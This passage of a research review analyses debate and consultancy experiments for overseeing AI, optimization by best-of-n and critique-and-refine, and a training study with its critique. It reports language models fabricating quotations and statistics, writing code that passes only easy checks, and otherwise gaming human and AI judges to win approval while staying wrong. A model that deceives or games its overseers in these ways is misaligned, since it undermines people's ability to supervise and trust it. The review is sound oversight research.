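The same problem affects the main result from Carro and colleagues, whose five experiments with 507 people included debate and consultancy. Each person judged one question about a scientific or technological development, with Claude Opus 4.5 as adviser. The researchers first asked about the general topic (for example, whether anyone had built a reliable supersonic aircraft). They then asked which of two specific claims was true (for example, whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only paid for research into them). They kept roughly equal numbers of people who were right and wrong about the general topic, so they could detect both corrections and new mistakes.

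| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.3%) |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Right after | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.8%) |

Carro and colleagues conclude that debate works and consultancy doesn't, because the improvement was significant in debate (p = 0.028) but not in consultancy (p = 1.0). These two results don't test whether debate works better than consultancy, but the counts in the table allow a rough test of that.

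Debate leads by nine points on final accuracy, which could well be chance (p ≈ 0.25). It leads by 19 points on change in accuracy (p ≈ 0.03), but that comparison favors debate because its judges started ten points lower, with more wrong answers to correct and fewer right ones to lose. If everyone had ignored the advisers and tossed a coin for their final answer, the debate group's accuracy would still have been expected to rise by nine points.

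The fairest comparison groups judges by whether their initial answer was right. Among those who began with the right answer, 11% abandoned it after a debate and 44% after a consultancy. Among those who began with the wrong answer, 35% corrected it after a debate and 41% after a consultancy. If half the judges in each condition had started with the right answer, these rates would have left 62% right after debate and 49% after consultancy. The difference is just significant (p ≈ 0.045), so the evidence favours debate, but less decisively than the headline result suggests.

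Debate seems to help mainly because the second adviser gives people a reason to resist the first. In Carro and colleagues' study, debate was no better than consultancy at correcting people who were wrong, but it was much better at keeping people from abandoning a right answer. Rahman and colleagues likewise found that, at every level of initial confidence, fewer judges abandoned a right answer in debate than in consultancy, while the rates of correction didn't differ significantly.

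The starting points differed partly because the groups were balanced on the general topic but not on the specific question. Among people who were wrong about the general topic, 20% of the debate group and 38% of the consultancy group began with the right answer to the specific question. Carro and colleagues also offered different rates of pay for the two formats, which may have attracted different people. It would be safer to record each judge's answer to the specific question first, then randomize separately among those who are right and those who are wrong.

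A non-significant difference can mislead too. In another condition, 89 people read a debate and then answered a question on a different claim within the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 57.6% for people questioned on the claim they had read about. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of debate carries over. But the uncertainty range for the difference runs from 13 points worse to 15 points better for those questioned on a different claim, and their 58.4% wasn't reliably above chance.

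Judges' confidence is worth recording because it can rise while their accuracy falls. In consultancy, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale as accuracy slipped. In debate, it rose only from 58 to 68. Carro and colleagues also sorted 216 people who had read debates into 72 groups of three and combined their verdicts, weighting each vote by the voter's confidence. The groups were right 45.8% of the time before the debates and 65.3% after. With ordinary majority voting, they went from 43.1% to 62.5%. Both methods gained 14 groups, and weighting was ahead by two groups both before and after, so there is little evidence that the weighting itself made much difference. The researchers did not form groups from people who had read consultancies, so nobody knows whether voting would have corrected those judges' mistakes or amplified them.

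### How far AI judges can stand in for people

Both teams also ran their experiments with AI judges in place of people. Rahman and colleagues found that GPT-4o with no assigned persona judged debates correctly 69.8% of the time, nearly the same as people's 70.1%. AI judges given personas based on the human participants reached 78.5%. Debate beat consultancy for every kind of AI judge they tried, as it did for people.

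Equally accurate judges can still reach different verdicts. GPT-4o without a persona agreed with the human judge in 68% of debates. This is modest, since two judges who are each right 70% of the time would agree in 58% even if their mistakes were unrelated. In consultancy, the format closest to a person reading one selected argument, agreement was 52%, about what coin tosses would give. Personas raised this to 65%.

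AI judges can also move in the opposite direction from people. Carro and colleagues instructed some models to hold the false general belief, then showed them debates.

| Judge holding the false general belief | Right before the debate | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13% | 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17% | 6% |

An experimenter using Gemini 2.5 Pro would have predicted the direction of the human result, while one using either of the other two models would have concluded that debate entrenches mistakes. These models may have been following instructions instead of weighing evidence, because they were prompted both to answer from the assigned perspective and to change their minds if the reasons were strong enough.

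Leaving out the instruction creates a different problem because the models already know many of the answers. Claude Sonnet 4 started at 85% and fell to 79% after debates, while GPT-5.2 started at 85% and rose to 90%. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48%. People had started at 41%. A judge that starts at 85% can fall much further than it can rise, so its average change is weak evidence of how arguments affect someone who starts with no idea of the answer.

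Before relying on an AI judge, an experimenter should have it and human judges read some of the same transcripts, and compare how often each abandons a right answer and how often each corrects a wrong one. If they match only in final accuracy, there is no reason to expect them to respond alike when the arguments become more persuasive.

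## Strengthening the arguments step by step

To find out how people respond as arguments become more persuasive, an experimenter needs several versions of the same case at increasing strengths. A plain version and a heavily optimized one aren't enough, because accuracy may rise and then fall between them, as it did in the n-argument model. An experimenter using that model would conclude that selection helps judges if they compared one draft with five, but that it harms judges if they compared one draft with thirty. Testing several strengths also shows where the decline begins, which a developer needs to know before deciding how hard to optimize.

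### One pool of drafts

The simplest design extends the comparison between a first draft and the best of many. For each assigned answer, right or wrong, the AI writes a pool of draft arguments, say 64. One group of judges reads a draft picked at random, and other groups read the most persuasive of 4, of 16 or of all 64. The AI's instructions are the same for every group, so any difference between the groups comes from how many drafts the argument was selected from.

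Length needs to be controlled because a longer argument may persuade simply by being longer. In early trials, Khan and colleagues found that rewritten arguments won more often but were also longer, so they couldn't tell whether the arguments were any better. They then asked debaters for about 100 words per argument and rejected drafts under 70 words or over 150.

The drafts should also all be generated at the same temperature, the setting that controls how varied a model's output is. Khan and colleagues used 0.4 for single drafts and 0.8 for most searches over several drafts, so the temperature changed along with the number of drafts. They raised it again for debaters with 32 drafts, and suspect that this is why 32 worked no better than 16.

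### Best-of-n

In each round of argument, Khan and colleagues' version of best-of-n works as follows.

1. The adviser writes n arguments for its assigned answer.
2. A program verifies the quotations.
3. A second AI, the preference model, reads each argument without seeing the story, just as the judge will. In a debate, it also reads a stock reply in place of the opponent's argument, which doesn't exist yet.
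4. The preference model says which answer it believes. The probability it gives to the adviser's answer becomes the argument's score.
5. The argument with the highest score goes to the judge, and the program discards the rest.

The scores can be very close together. In one example, the preference model was 99.98% convinced by one draft and 95% convinced by another.

Researchers usually describe the strength of the search by how far it moves the AI's output from what it would have written without selection. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate. Suppose a draft scores higher than a share u of all drafts the AI might write. Best-of-n makes that draft n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely to appear as it would be without selection. With n = 16, the very best drafts become 16 times as likely, while a middling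 draft almost never appears. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the drafts that best-of-n selects gives

distance = log n − (n − 1)/n

| Drafts (n) | Distance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 3.17 |
| 256 | 4.55 |

These figures describe a single choice. Over three rounds with 16 drafts each, the distances add up to about 5.5.

The formula assumes that no two drafts tie. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives it as an upper bound, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows how loose that bound can be. If a model has only two equally likely outputs, the true distance never exceeds 0.69, however many drafts the model writes. The distance is similarly limited when a model's drafts are near-duplicates.

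The formula is still useful for spacing the strengths. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that performance grows roughly with the square root of the distance, up to a limit set by how much data trained the reward model. For 1, 4, 16 and 64 drafts, the square root of the distance is 0, 0.80, 1.35 and 1.78, so quadrupling the number of drafts each time gives fairly even steps. A large AI model supplied the "true" scores in that work, so human judges may respond differently.

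With the factor n·uⁿ⁻¹, an experimenter can also use fewer judges. People judge drafts from all parts of the pool once, and the experimenter weights each verdict by how much more likely best-of-n is than random choice to select that draft. One set of verdicts then gives an estimate for every n. The estimates are less precise at high n, where most of the weight falls on a few drafts. For n = 16, a thousand verdicts on randomly chosen drafts give only about as much precision as 120 unweighted ones, so it makes sense to collect extra verdicts on the highest-scoring drafts.

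### Critique-and-refine

Critique-and-refine is meant to improve a draft, whereas best-of-n can only select from what the AI has already written. A critic model with access to the story writes several criticisms of the adviser's argument, for example that it repeats a quotation or misses a better passage. A preference model picks the most helpful criticism, and the adviser uses it to rewrite the argument. Researchers can combine the two methods by generating several rewrites and keeping the most persuasive.

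In Khan and colleagues' experiments, critique-and-refine made advisers more persuasive than a single draft did, but less persuasive than best-of-n. It also made advisers concede more often. When an adviser was defending a wrong answer, the critic sometimes demanded evidence that didn't exist, and the adviser conceded.

Critique-and-refine has no simple distance formula, and distances can mislead even for methods that have one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that reinforcement learning had to move a model further from its starting point than best-of-n did for the same effect, but that the relationship between the optimized score and the true score was similar for both methods. Comparing methods by how much approval their outputs receive is therefore safer.

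### Approval as a measure of persuasiveness

Khan and colleagues measured persuasiveness by approval because it requires no answer key. In consultancy, they counted how often the judge accepted the consultant's answer, averaged over right and wrong assignments. In debate, they ran a tournament between 20 debaters, made from four language models with different amounts of best-of-n and critique-and-refine. Each pair argued both sides of every question, and the win rates gave each debater an Elo rating, the system used in chess. A debater rated E₁ should beat one rated E₂ with probability

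1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

The best-of-16 version of GPT-4-Turbo had a rating of 141, so it should beat a debater rated zero about 69% of the time.

They tuned their instructions to raise approval instead of the judge's accuracy, because tuning for accuracy would have rewarded an adviser for conceding whenever its answer was wrong. The judge would then get every question right, but the experiment would reveal nothing about how the judge would handle an adviser that didn't concede.

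More persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate. Debaters won more often with the right answer than with the wrong one, and this gap was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) found the same relationship, also with AI judges, when an evolutionary search improved the debaters' strategies.

The AI judge became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, because optimization helped consultants arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that their models already argued well for right answers and badly for wrong ones, so arguments for wrong answers had more room to improve.

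Part of the decline is arithmetic, because half of the answers in consultancy are wrong and a judge who accepts more than half of all answers must accept some wrong ones. If the approval rate w is above one half, accuracy can't exceed 1.5 − w. The ceiling is 90% at an approval rate of 60%, 70% at 80%, and 50% when the judge accepts everything. Khan and colleagues added that last point, which is true by definition, to their data when they fitted trend lines, and it tilts the lines downwards. Debate between equally strong advisers has no such ceiling, because a stronger debater also faces a stronger opponent and each side still wins half the time on average. The two curves therefore differ partly because a stronger consultant gets more answers accepted, which lowers the ceiling on accuracy.

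### People at the highest strength

Khan and colleagues used AI judges for all the curves they plotted against n, win rate or Elo rating. Their main experiment with human judges, which produced 953 verdicts, tested only best-of-16 arguments.

| | People | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| No argument | 60% | 48% |

In consultancy, people did much better than the AI judges, which were barely above chance. People who read an argument were still 18 points more accurate than those who read none, though quotations from the hidden story probably account for part of that gain, and the no-argument figure came from a separate batch of questions. Even so, people's verdicts remained informative when the argument was the best of 16 drafts.

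Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, both when they read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could ask questions (p = 0.048). In 74% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to extract key evidence from a consultant who was hiding it. In 67% of the wrong debate verdicts, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations. These were also the most common causes of wrong verdicts in Michael and colleagues' study.

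People's stated confidence also matched their accuracy more closely in debate than in consultancy. When Khan and colleagues dropped the verdicts people gave with less than 75% confidence on finished debate transcripts, 65% of the verdicts remained, and 94% of those were right. At every confidence cutoff, the remaining verdicts were more accurate in debate.

Combining several people's verdicts on a question raised accuracy in every format, and in debate it reached 95% to 98%. In consultancy, each judge read a freshly generated transcript in which the consultant defended a randomly chosen answer, so a group's verdicts often drew on arguments for both answers. Voting may help much less when everyone has read the same persuasive argument for the same wrong answer.

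The study's closest equivalent to a curve for human judges is a follow-up experiment with 519 verdicts and two weaker advisers, Claude 2.1 with 4 drafts and GPT-3.5 with 16. As consultants, both were less persuasive than GPT-4-Turbo, and judges' accuracy differed less between consultants assigned the right answer and those assigned the wrong one. In debate, people were less accurate with the weaker advisers. Both results are consistent with the direction of the AI curves. But the experiment changed the model and the questions as well as the search, so it can't show the effect of increasing the search for a single model.

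Khan and colleagues also used several values of n in preliminary experiments with people. Debate accuracy stayed between 86% and 92%, but they changed the models, instructions and questions as well as n, so these results don't give a curve of accuracy against n either.

### Selecting for an AI and persuading a person

The two weaker advisers had very similar results with people, although AI judges had rated them 139 Elo points apart. The higher-rated of the two was only 62 points below GPT-4-Turbo, which people found clearly more persuasive. Khan and colleagues conclude that different things persuade people and AI models.

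*ARGUS* (2026) describes a system whose arguments were preferred to its rivals' by both AI judges and three human annotators, but for partly different reasons. The AI judges put more weight on structure, explicit reasoning and dense evidence, while the people also valued vivid narration and naturalness. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two law graduates compared 180 pairs of legal arguments. AI judges consistently found GPT-4o's arguments the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked them last. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs, so no scorer could have matched both of them closely.

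If an AI picks the best of n drafts, n overstates the selection pressure on people. Suppose the AI's scores and a person's reactions both follow a normal distribution, with a correlation of 0.5. The AI's favorite of 16 drafts will on average be 1.77 standard deviations above the mean on the AI's scores, but only 0.88 above it on the person's reactions. The person could have got nearly as persuasive an argument by choosing the best of three drafts themselves. A flat human curve might therefore mean that people resist selection, or that the search optimized for the AI's scores rather than people's reactions. The experimenter can tell these apart by checking whether people's approval rises with n. If it doesn't, the experiment hasn't put people under increasing pressure.

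### When the AI also chooses its answer

In a 2026 study, the research group Arcadia Alignment let the search change the answer as well as the argument. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote solutions to 28 problems in programming, formal proof and visual puzzles, and weaker AI models, rather than people, judged them.

For each problem, Sonnet wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. The resulting tree had about 52,500 pieces of text and cost roughly $500 per problem. At the end of each branch, the judge estimated the probability that the solution was correct. The researchers then worked backwards through the tree. To simulate a critic with m attempts, they gave more weight to the critiques that most lowered the judge's score for a solution. To simulate a proposer with n attempts, they gave more weight to the solutions that still scored well after those critiques.

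The same tree gives results for every strength. Best-of-n selects the solution ranked r-th from the bottom in a pool of N with probability (r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ. With 50 solutions and n = 20, the top solution has a 33% chance of being selected. Estimates at high strengths therefore depend on very few texts and become noisy.

On the ten programming problems without a critic, approval rose and accuracy fell as the proposer went from one attempt to twenty. The judge increasingly chose solutions that looked right but failed the tests. On the visual puzzles, the same increase in attempts raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

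On the programming problems, adding a critic lowered approval, raised accuracy and removed the decline. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further, but on formal proofs it increased approval and reduced accuracy. Choosing the strongest critiques instead of ordinary ones made almost no overall difference, though the data were too noisy to rule out a small benefit. The results may have varied because, on individual programming problems, stronger critics helped when they could find an input on which the program failed. On one problem where even the best critic couldn't find such an input, searching for stronger critiques made the results worse.

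Arcadia Alignment measured the proposer's accuracy (the share of selected solutions that were correct) instead of the judge's. It reasoned that training can improve a model even if the judge's verdicts are often wrong, provided that the judge tends to score correct solutions higher. Suppose half of a model's solutions are correct, and the judge gives every correct one 0.9 and every wrong one 0.8. If the judge accepts anything above 0.5, it accepts them all and is right half the time. But the highest-scoring of ten solutions is correct unless all ten are wrong, which happens about once in a thousand problems.

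This is the right measure for a developer who wants to know what training on the judge's scores would produce. It doesn't show whether people's verdicts remain informative, because the search can raise the proposer's accuracy by finding a better solution.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a similar decline in AI judges, both when training a model on its own approval and when using only best-of-n selection on code and competition mathematics. In the training experiment on school mathematics, the judge's approval rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed near 20%. Zhou had suppressed the model's reasoning to keep accuracy low, so there were many wrong answers that training could make more convincing. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same wrong answers, so testing the selected arguments on a second AI judge is a weak safeguard. When the judge had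 to commit to its own answer before using the one it was shown, it accepted 1% of the wrong answers instead of 72%. This remedy requires a judge who can solve the problem, which people supervising a more capable AI often can't do.

### Changing the rhetoric on one side

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had people judge debates about four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one AI accused the culprit and another accused the innocent suspect whom earlier readers had found most suspicious. The researchers altered only one side of each debate.

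Each story had one unaltered debate. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments and left the other side's unchanged, using one of four techniques that exploit known weaknesses in human judgment, such as a tendency to be impressed by length or technical language. They applied each technique to the true side and to the false side, and made two versions of each, which produced 64 altered debates and 68 in all. The evidence stayed mostly the same, though the longer versions added a supporting reason.

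After exclusions, 369 people each judged one debate and earned a small bonus if they named the culprit. In the altered debates, they sided with the altered side 58.6% of the time, 8.6 percentage points more than half (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2).

Liu and colleagues estimated the shift with a signed regression. Side A always spoke first, and X is +1 if they altered side A, −1 if they altered side B and 0 if they altered neither. The model is

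log-odds of choosing side A = α + βX

Here α measures any general preference for side A, and β measures how far the rhetoric moves people towards the side that uses it. The estimates, α = 0.448 and β = 0.366, imply that 69.3% of people choose side A when it has the altered text and 52.0% when side B does. The 8.6-point shift is half the gap between these percentages.

Altering both sides in turn is essential. People chose side A in 70.8% of the unaltered debates, 66.9% of those in which side A had the altered text, and 49.7% of those in which side B had it. If the researchers had altered only side A, they would have found no benefit from the rhetoric, because the effect appears only when side B has the altered text.

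The model fits the unaltered debates poorly, predicting 61.0% when the actual figure was 70.8%. Only 72 people judged these debates, so the difference could be chance. Still, because of the poor fit, the study is much better evidence for how altering one side compares with altering the other than for the claim that rewriting made each argument stronger than the original.

No single technique had a statistically significant effect. The estimates ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, all in the expected direction, but only 72 to 76 people judged debates altered with each technique. Each estimate used about a quarter of the altered debates, so it had roughly twice the uncertainty of the combined estimate. A technique needed a shift of about 11 points to reach significance, and the largest estimate just missed (p = 0.052). The researchers would have needed around 250 people per technique to have an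 80% chance of detecting a shift of 8.6 points. The data also provide no evidence that one technique works better than another.

The way Liu and colleagues chose the texts limits the result further. Six AI models judged each altered debate. The researchers kept a debate only if at least one model moved towards the altered side and none moved away, and otherwise regenerated it. The 8.6-point figure therefore applies to texts that had already swayed an AI, and an ordinary attempt at the same techniques would probably have less effect on people. Selecting texts by human reactions might produce a larger effect, because this screen discarded any text that could sway people but swayed none of the models. Some texts may also have needed more attempts than others, so the study has no single level of selection pressure to plot on a curve.

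The debates were also very hard to judge. Liu and colleagues report that people were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, which implies that they were right in about 51% of the unaltered debates. People's verdicts therefore contained almost no information that the rhetoric could remove. The true side spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the difference by speaking order may reflect which stories were easier.

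People who correctly identified the altered side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the rhetoric may have protected them. However, the researchers asked about it only after the verdict, and people may have been more inclined to call a side biased if they had already rejected it.

The result is compatible with Khan and colleagues' finding that stronger debaters help the judge. They strengthened both debaters equally, so any advantage from style alone would largely cancel out, whereas Liu and colleagues gave the advantage to one side. A human experiment could test both situations by independently giving the true side and the false side 1, 4 or 16 drafts to choose from. The sides would have equal numbers of drafts in three of the nine combinations, and the other six would show how much accuracy depends on which side has more. With 200 verdicts per combination,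 the experiment would need 1,800 verdicts, fewer than a third of the 6,476 that Khan and colleagues collected.

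## Comparing judgments before and after training on human feedback

Training an AI on people's ratings changes how it writes every answer, whereas choosing among its drafts leaves the AI unchanged. An experimenter can measure the effect on judges by saving a copy of a model, training the original on human feedback, and having people judge both versions' answers to the same questions. Wen and colleagues established this design in a study published at ICLR 2025. People accepted many more wrong answers from the trained model than from the saved copy. Critics later found faults in the training that could explain much of this increase, so the study is better evidence about how people judge such answers than about what ordinary training does to a model.

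### The models, the rewards and the judges

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues used QuALITY questions with two options, the right answer and the best distractor. They trained Llama 2 7B, a small language model from Meta, to imitate 531 answers and arguments from Michael and colleagues' experiments. For each question, the model picked an option and argued for it. They then trained two versions of this model by reinforcement learning, each with a different reward model. The task-specific reward came from a model trained to predict the verdicts of Khan and colleagues' judges. The general reward came from a model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two language models and pick the better one.

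The programming task came from APPS, a collection of hard problems with an average of 34 tests each, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem. The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they simulated the verdicts. In a pilot study, programmers often judged a program by running simple tests of their own, 2.4 on average. The simulated judge therefore accepted any program that passed the two easiest tests. Its verdicts correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between different people's verdicts (0.63).

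Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading task. They had three minutes per question and could consult the story. Ten students of computing or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Wen and colleagues had hired 45 people for the reading task and 20 for the programming task, then dropped those who agreed blindly, cheated or worked carelessly during practice. Each judge saw a question only once and didn't know which version of the model had answered it.

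Judges rated their confidence that an answer was right as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Anything above 50% counted as acceptance, so "I'm not sure" counted as rejection.

### More approval, mostly for wrong answers

Both versions answered the same 250 questions in each task.

| Task and reward | Change in approval rate | Incorrect verdicts, before and after training | False acceptance rate, before and after training |
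|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed. With the general reward, it fell by 1.8 points, as Wen and colleagues show in their opening figure.

They calculated the false acceptance rate only on questions that both versions got wrong. Without this restriction, the rate can rise even if no answer becomes more convincing. Suppose a model gives 40 wrong answers. Twenty are blatantly wrong, and judges accept 10% of them. The other 20 are subtly wrong, and judges accept 50% of them. The false acceptance rate is 30%. If training corrects all the blatant mistakes and leaves the subtle ones unchanged, the rate rises to 50%.

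The restriction has another advantage in the reading task, where each question has only two options. If the model is wrong both before and after training, it has chosen the same wrong answer both times, so apart from chance, the judges' verdicts can differ only because of the arguments. The rise from 41.0% to 65.1% is therefore a comparison between two arguments for the same answer, much like one made using consultancy with assigned answers. The comparison is less controlled for programming because two wrong programs can have different errors, some more serious than others.

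The drawback is a smaller and less typical sample. Wen and colleagues first drew 200 questions, 100 that both versions answered correctly and 100 that both answered incorrectly. They then added 50 that only one version answered correctly, and weighted the results to represent all questions. The false acceptance rates are therefore based on about 100 questions per task. These questions were probably harder than average, since both versions got them wrong, and judges might accept other wrong answers at a different rate.

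The 58.5% error rate in the first row is worse than chance. As in consultancy, accuracy is ½ + (a − f)/2 when half the answers are right, where *a* is the share of right answers accepted and *f* is the share of wrong answers accepted. After training, judges therefore accepted wrong answers 17 percentage points more often than right ones, whereas before training they had accepted right answers about 14 points more often. The rule about unsure judges can't explain this reversal, because a judge who was unsure about every answer would be wrong only about half the time. With one verdict on each of 250 questions, the standard error would be a little over three points, so the reversal is probably real, but it is less certain than the rise in errors.

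The same arithmetic shows where the extra approval came from. If half the answers are right both before and after training, the change in *a* is the change in approval minus the change in the error rate, and the change in *f* is their sum. With the task-specific reward, judges accepted about 10 points fewer right answers and 22 points more wrong ones. With the general reward, they accepted 2 points more right answers and 17 points more wrong ones. These estimates cover all wrong answers, so they differ from the table's last column. Nearly all of the gain went to wrong answers, whereas in the earlier hardware shop example, better presentation made customers accept more answers of both kinds.

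### How the answers misled people

Wen and colleagues read the judges' explanations to find out what had changed. Both versions invented evidence for wrong answers, but the trained version's evidence was more convincing. One question was about what would happen if funds went to open-access journals. Both versions wrongly answered that publishers would have more money. The untrained version gave a vague economic argument, while the trained one produced long invented quotations with statistics, including a gain of $1.7 billion a year for the British economy. The judge agreed and cited the statistics as the reason.

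The trained version also contradicted itself less. The untrained version sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, and judges noticed the switch.

Wrong programs from the trained version often passed all three to five tests that a judge wrote, while those from the untrained version typically failed the first. The trained version's programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so judges found it harder to locate a mistake by reading. In one example, the untrained version's program passed 58.3% of the problem's full set of tests and the trained version's passed only 26.8%. The judge found the untrained version's mistake, which was in a clearly separated function, but accepted the trained version's program after it passed every test the judge tried.

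This result is close to what the researchers rewarded, which was passing two easy tests. Judges also checked programs mainly with easy tests, so the model could write programs that passed simple checks and failed hard ones without any strategy for deceiving people.

### Confidence, effort and individual judges

After training, judges on the reading task became more likely to accept wrong answers with 100% confidence, while the increase on the programming task was mainly in answers accepted with 75% confidence. Wen and colleagues suggest that programmers knew the problems were hard and hesitated to declare any program free of mistakes. They also warn against treating the judges' stated confidence as a true probability, because the bonuses discouraged answering "unsure". A programmer who thought a program was equally likely to be right or wrong would earn $5 on average by claiming certainty,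 $3 by claiming 75% confidence and $2 by answering "unsure". The change in confidence is still informative, since the bonuses were the same before and after training.

A few easily misled judges could have produced the overall result, so the researchers compared each person's error rate on the two versions. The error rate rose for 71% of judges with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming. The average increase was statistically significant in each case (p = 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049), though barely so for the ten programmers.

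Judges didn't become careless either. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained version's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied. On the reading task, people used the full three minutes for both versions. This is weaker evidence of equal effort, because reading a longer argument leaves less time to check the story.

### A control trained on correctness

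Wen and colleagues also trained models that were rewarded only for correctness. The reading model had to choose the right option, and the programming model had to pass every test. People judged these models' outputs on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and false acceptance rose much less than it had with the original rewards. On the programming task, judges also became more confident and better calibrated. The researchers conclude that imperfect rewards had taught the other models to exploit human weaknesses.

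The programming control supports this conclusion better than the reading control. In programming, the program is the whole answer, so a reward for correctness improves what judges see. On the reading task, this reward did not depend on the argument, and the arguments were so unconvincing that many judges chose "unsure". Since "unsure" counted as rejection, a model with weak arguments would have a low false acceptance rate whatever it had learned about the truth from its reward. A fairer control would also train the arguments, but with verdicts from people who had time to check them.

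### Faults in the training

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll challenged the study in a critique published in ICLR Blogposts. They had meant to build on the study, so they first ran its code for the reading task with the general reward. They reproduced the basic pattern, in which the reward rose and accuracy slipped, but their trained models chose the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of answers. Even the starting model that Wen and colleagues had released chose B 88.5% of the time.

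Chandna and colleagues traced this to the text the model received. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but the code cut them to fewer than 500. They asked GPT-4o whether the shortened text contained enough information to answer each question, and it judged the text insufficient for 86% to 88% of them. GPT-4o could answer 92% to 95% of the questions from the full text, so it was a reasonable judge of what was missing.

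The reward model was even more limited, because it never received the story. Its inputs were only the question, the two options, the chosen answer and the argument. It couldn't distinguish real quotations from invented ones, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. The table of training data in Wen and colleagues' appendix also omits the story from the reward model's inputs, but it omits the story from the answering model's inputs too, so readers could not have learnt of the fault from the table.

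These faults change what the study measured. A model that can't find the answer and always picks the same letter is right about half the time by chance. If training then improves only its arguments, the setup closely resembles consultancy. Correctness in the original reading task was close to 50% both before and after training, as this explanation predicts. An honest model would have had little to gain, because it had no way to find the correct answer and wasn't rewarded for giving it.

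The correctness control doesn't remove this problem. A rise in correctness shows that the training code could improve a model, but a model can gain a little accuracy by learning which options tend to be right. People in Khan and colleagues' study similarly sometimes guessed the answer without reading an argument.

### The corrected run

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the full story available to both the answering model and the reward model. This required a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, which can read longer texts. They also had the answering model reason before answering and gave the reward model new instructions, including a way to distinguish verified quotations from unverified ones. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it fell from about 52% to 50%.

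The critics also put the two faults back while keeping the newer model and the other changes. Accuracy stayed near chance, so access to the full story explains most of the improvement in the corrected run. But the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell did not return. This conflicts with the critics' summary, which attributes that pattern entirely to the two faults. The newer model or the new instructions must have been enough to remove it, but the critics did not test which. The original result is therefore fragile, and its exact cause is unknown.

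Their test is also too narrow to show whether judges would be misled. A model whose reward rises while its accuracy stays flat would pass, although people might be accepting more of its wrong answers. Even the rise in accuracy to 72% doesn't show how convincing the remaining 28% of answers were. Suppose judges accept 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones before training, and 90% and 70% afterwards. With accuracy at 49% and then 72%, their verdicts would be correct 60% of the time before training and 73% after it, even though their acceptance of wrong answers had risen by 30 percentage points.

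Something similar happens with AI judges. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports experiments in which small language models learned from other models' verdicts. In 33 of 42 runs, hacking began before the accuracy of the answers written during training peaked, so rising accuracy does not guarantee that a judge is still catching mistakes. Late in training, the strongest judge accepted about half of all wrong answers, and the other judges accepted 76% to 99%. The strongest judge even accepted a fluent answer that added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31.

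The critics reran only one of the three set-ups, partly because they had limited computing power and each run needed eight specialized processors for about three days. They repeated none of the work with human judges. They argue that the task-specific reward must have had the same faults, which is convincing because its reward model was also trained without the story.

The critics' case is weaker for programming. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But the critics themselves would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect. They also measured the starting model's accuracy at 35%. If the trained model's accuracy was similar, judges who rejected every program unread would have been wrong about 35% of the time, while the real judges were wrong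 45.7% of the time after the model was trained. So the programming result is the best surviving evidence that rewarding answers for passing a typical person's checks can mislead people. However, the reward was a hand-made imitation of human judgment, and the judges were only ten students.

### The reply

Wen and colleagues responded in an earlier version of the critique, posted in December 2025. They described their trained models as model organisms, meaning models that researchers give a known flaw to study its effects. They wrote that they had intended the flaws in the reward but not the deception of people, and that they had never instructed the model to deceive, shown it examples of deception or explicitly rewarded deception. In their view, using a reward that a model can exploit doesn't make training a deliberate attempt to produce misbehaviour.

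They also argued that both choices were realistic. Popular training software often cuts long texts, and although the largest companies may have enough computing power to avoid this, many others may not. The reward model was not given the story because real raters can't check a long article in a few minutes, and Michael and Khan had hidden the story from their judges too.

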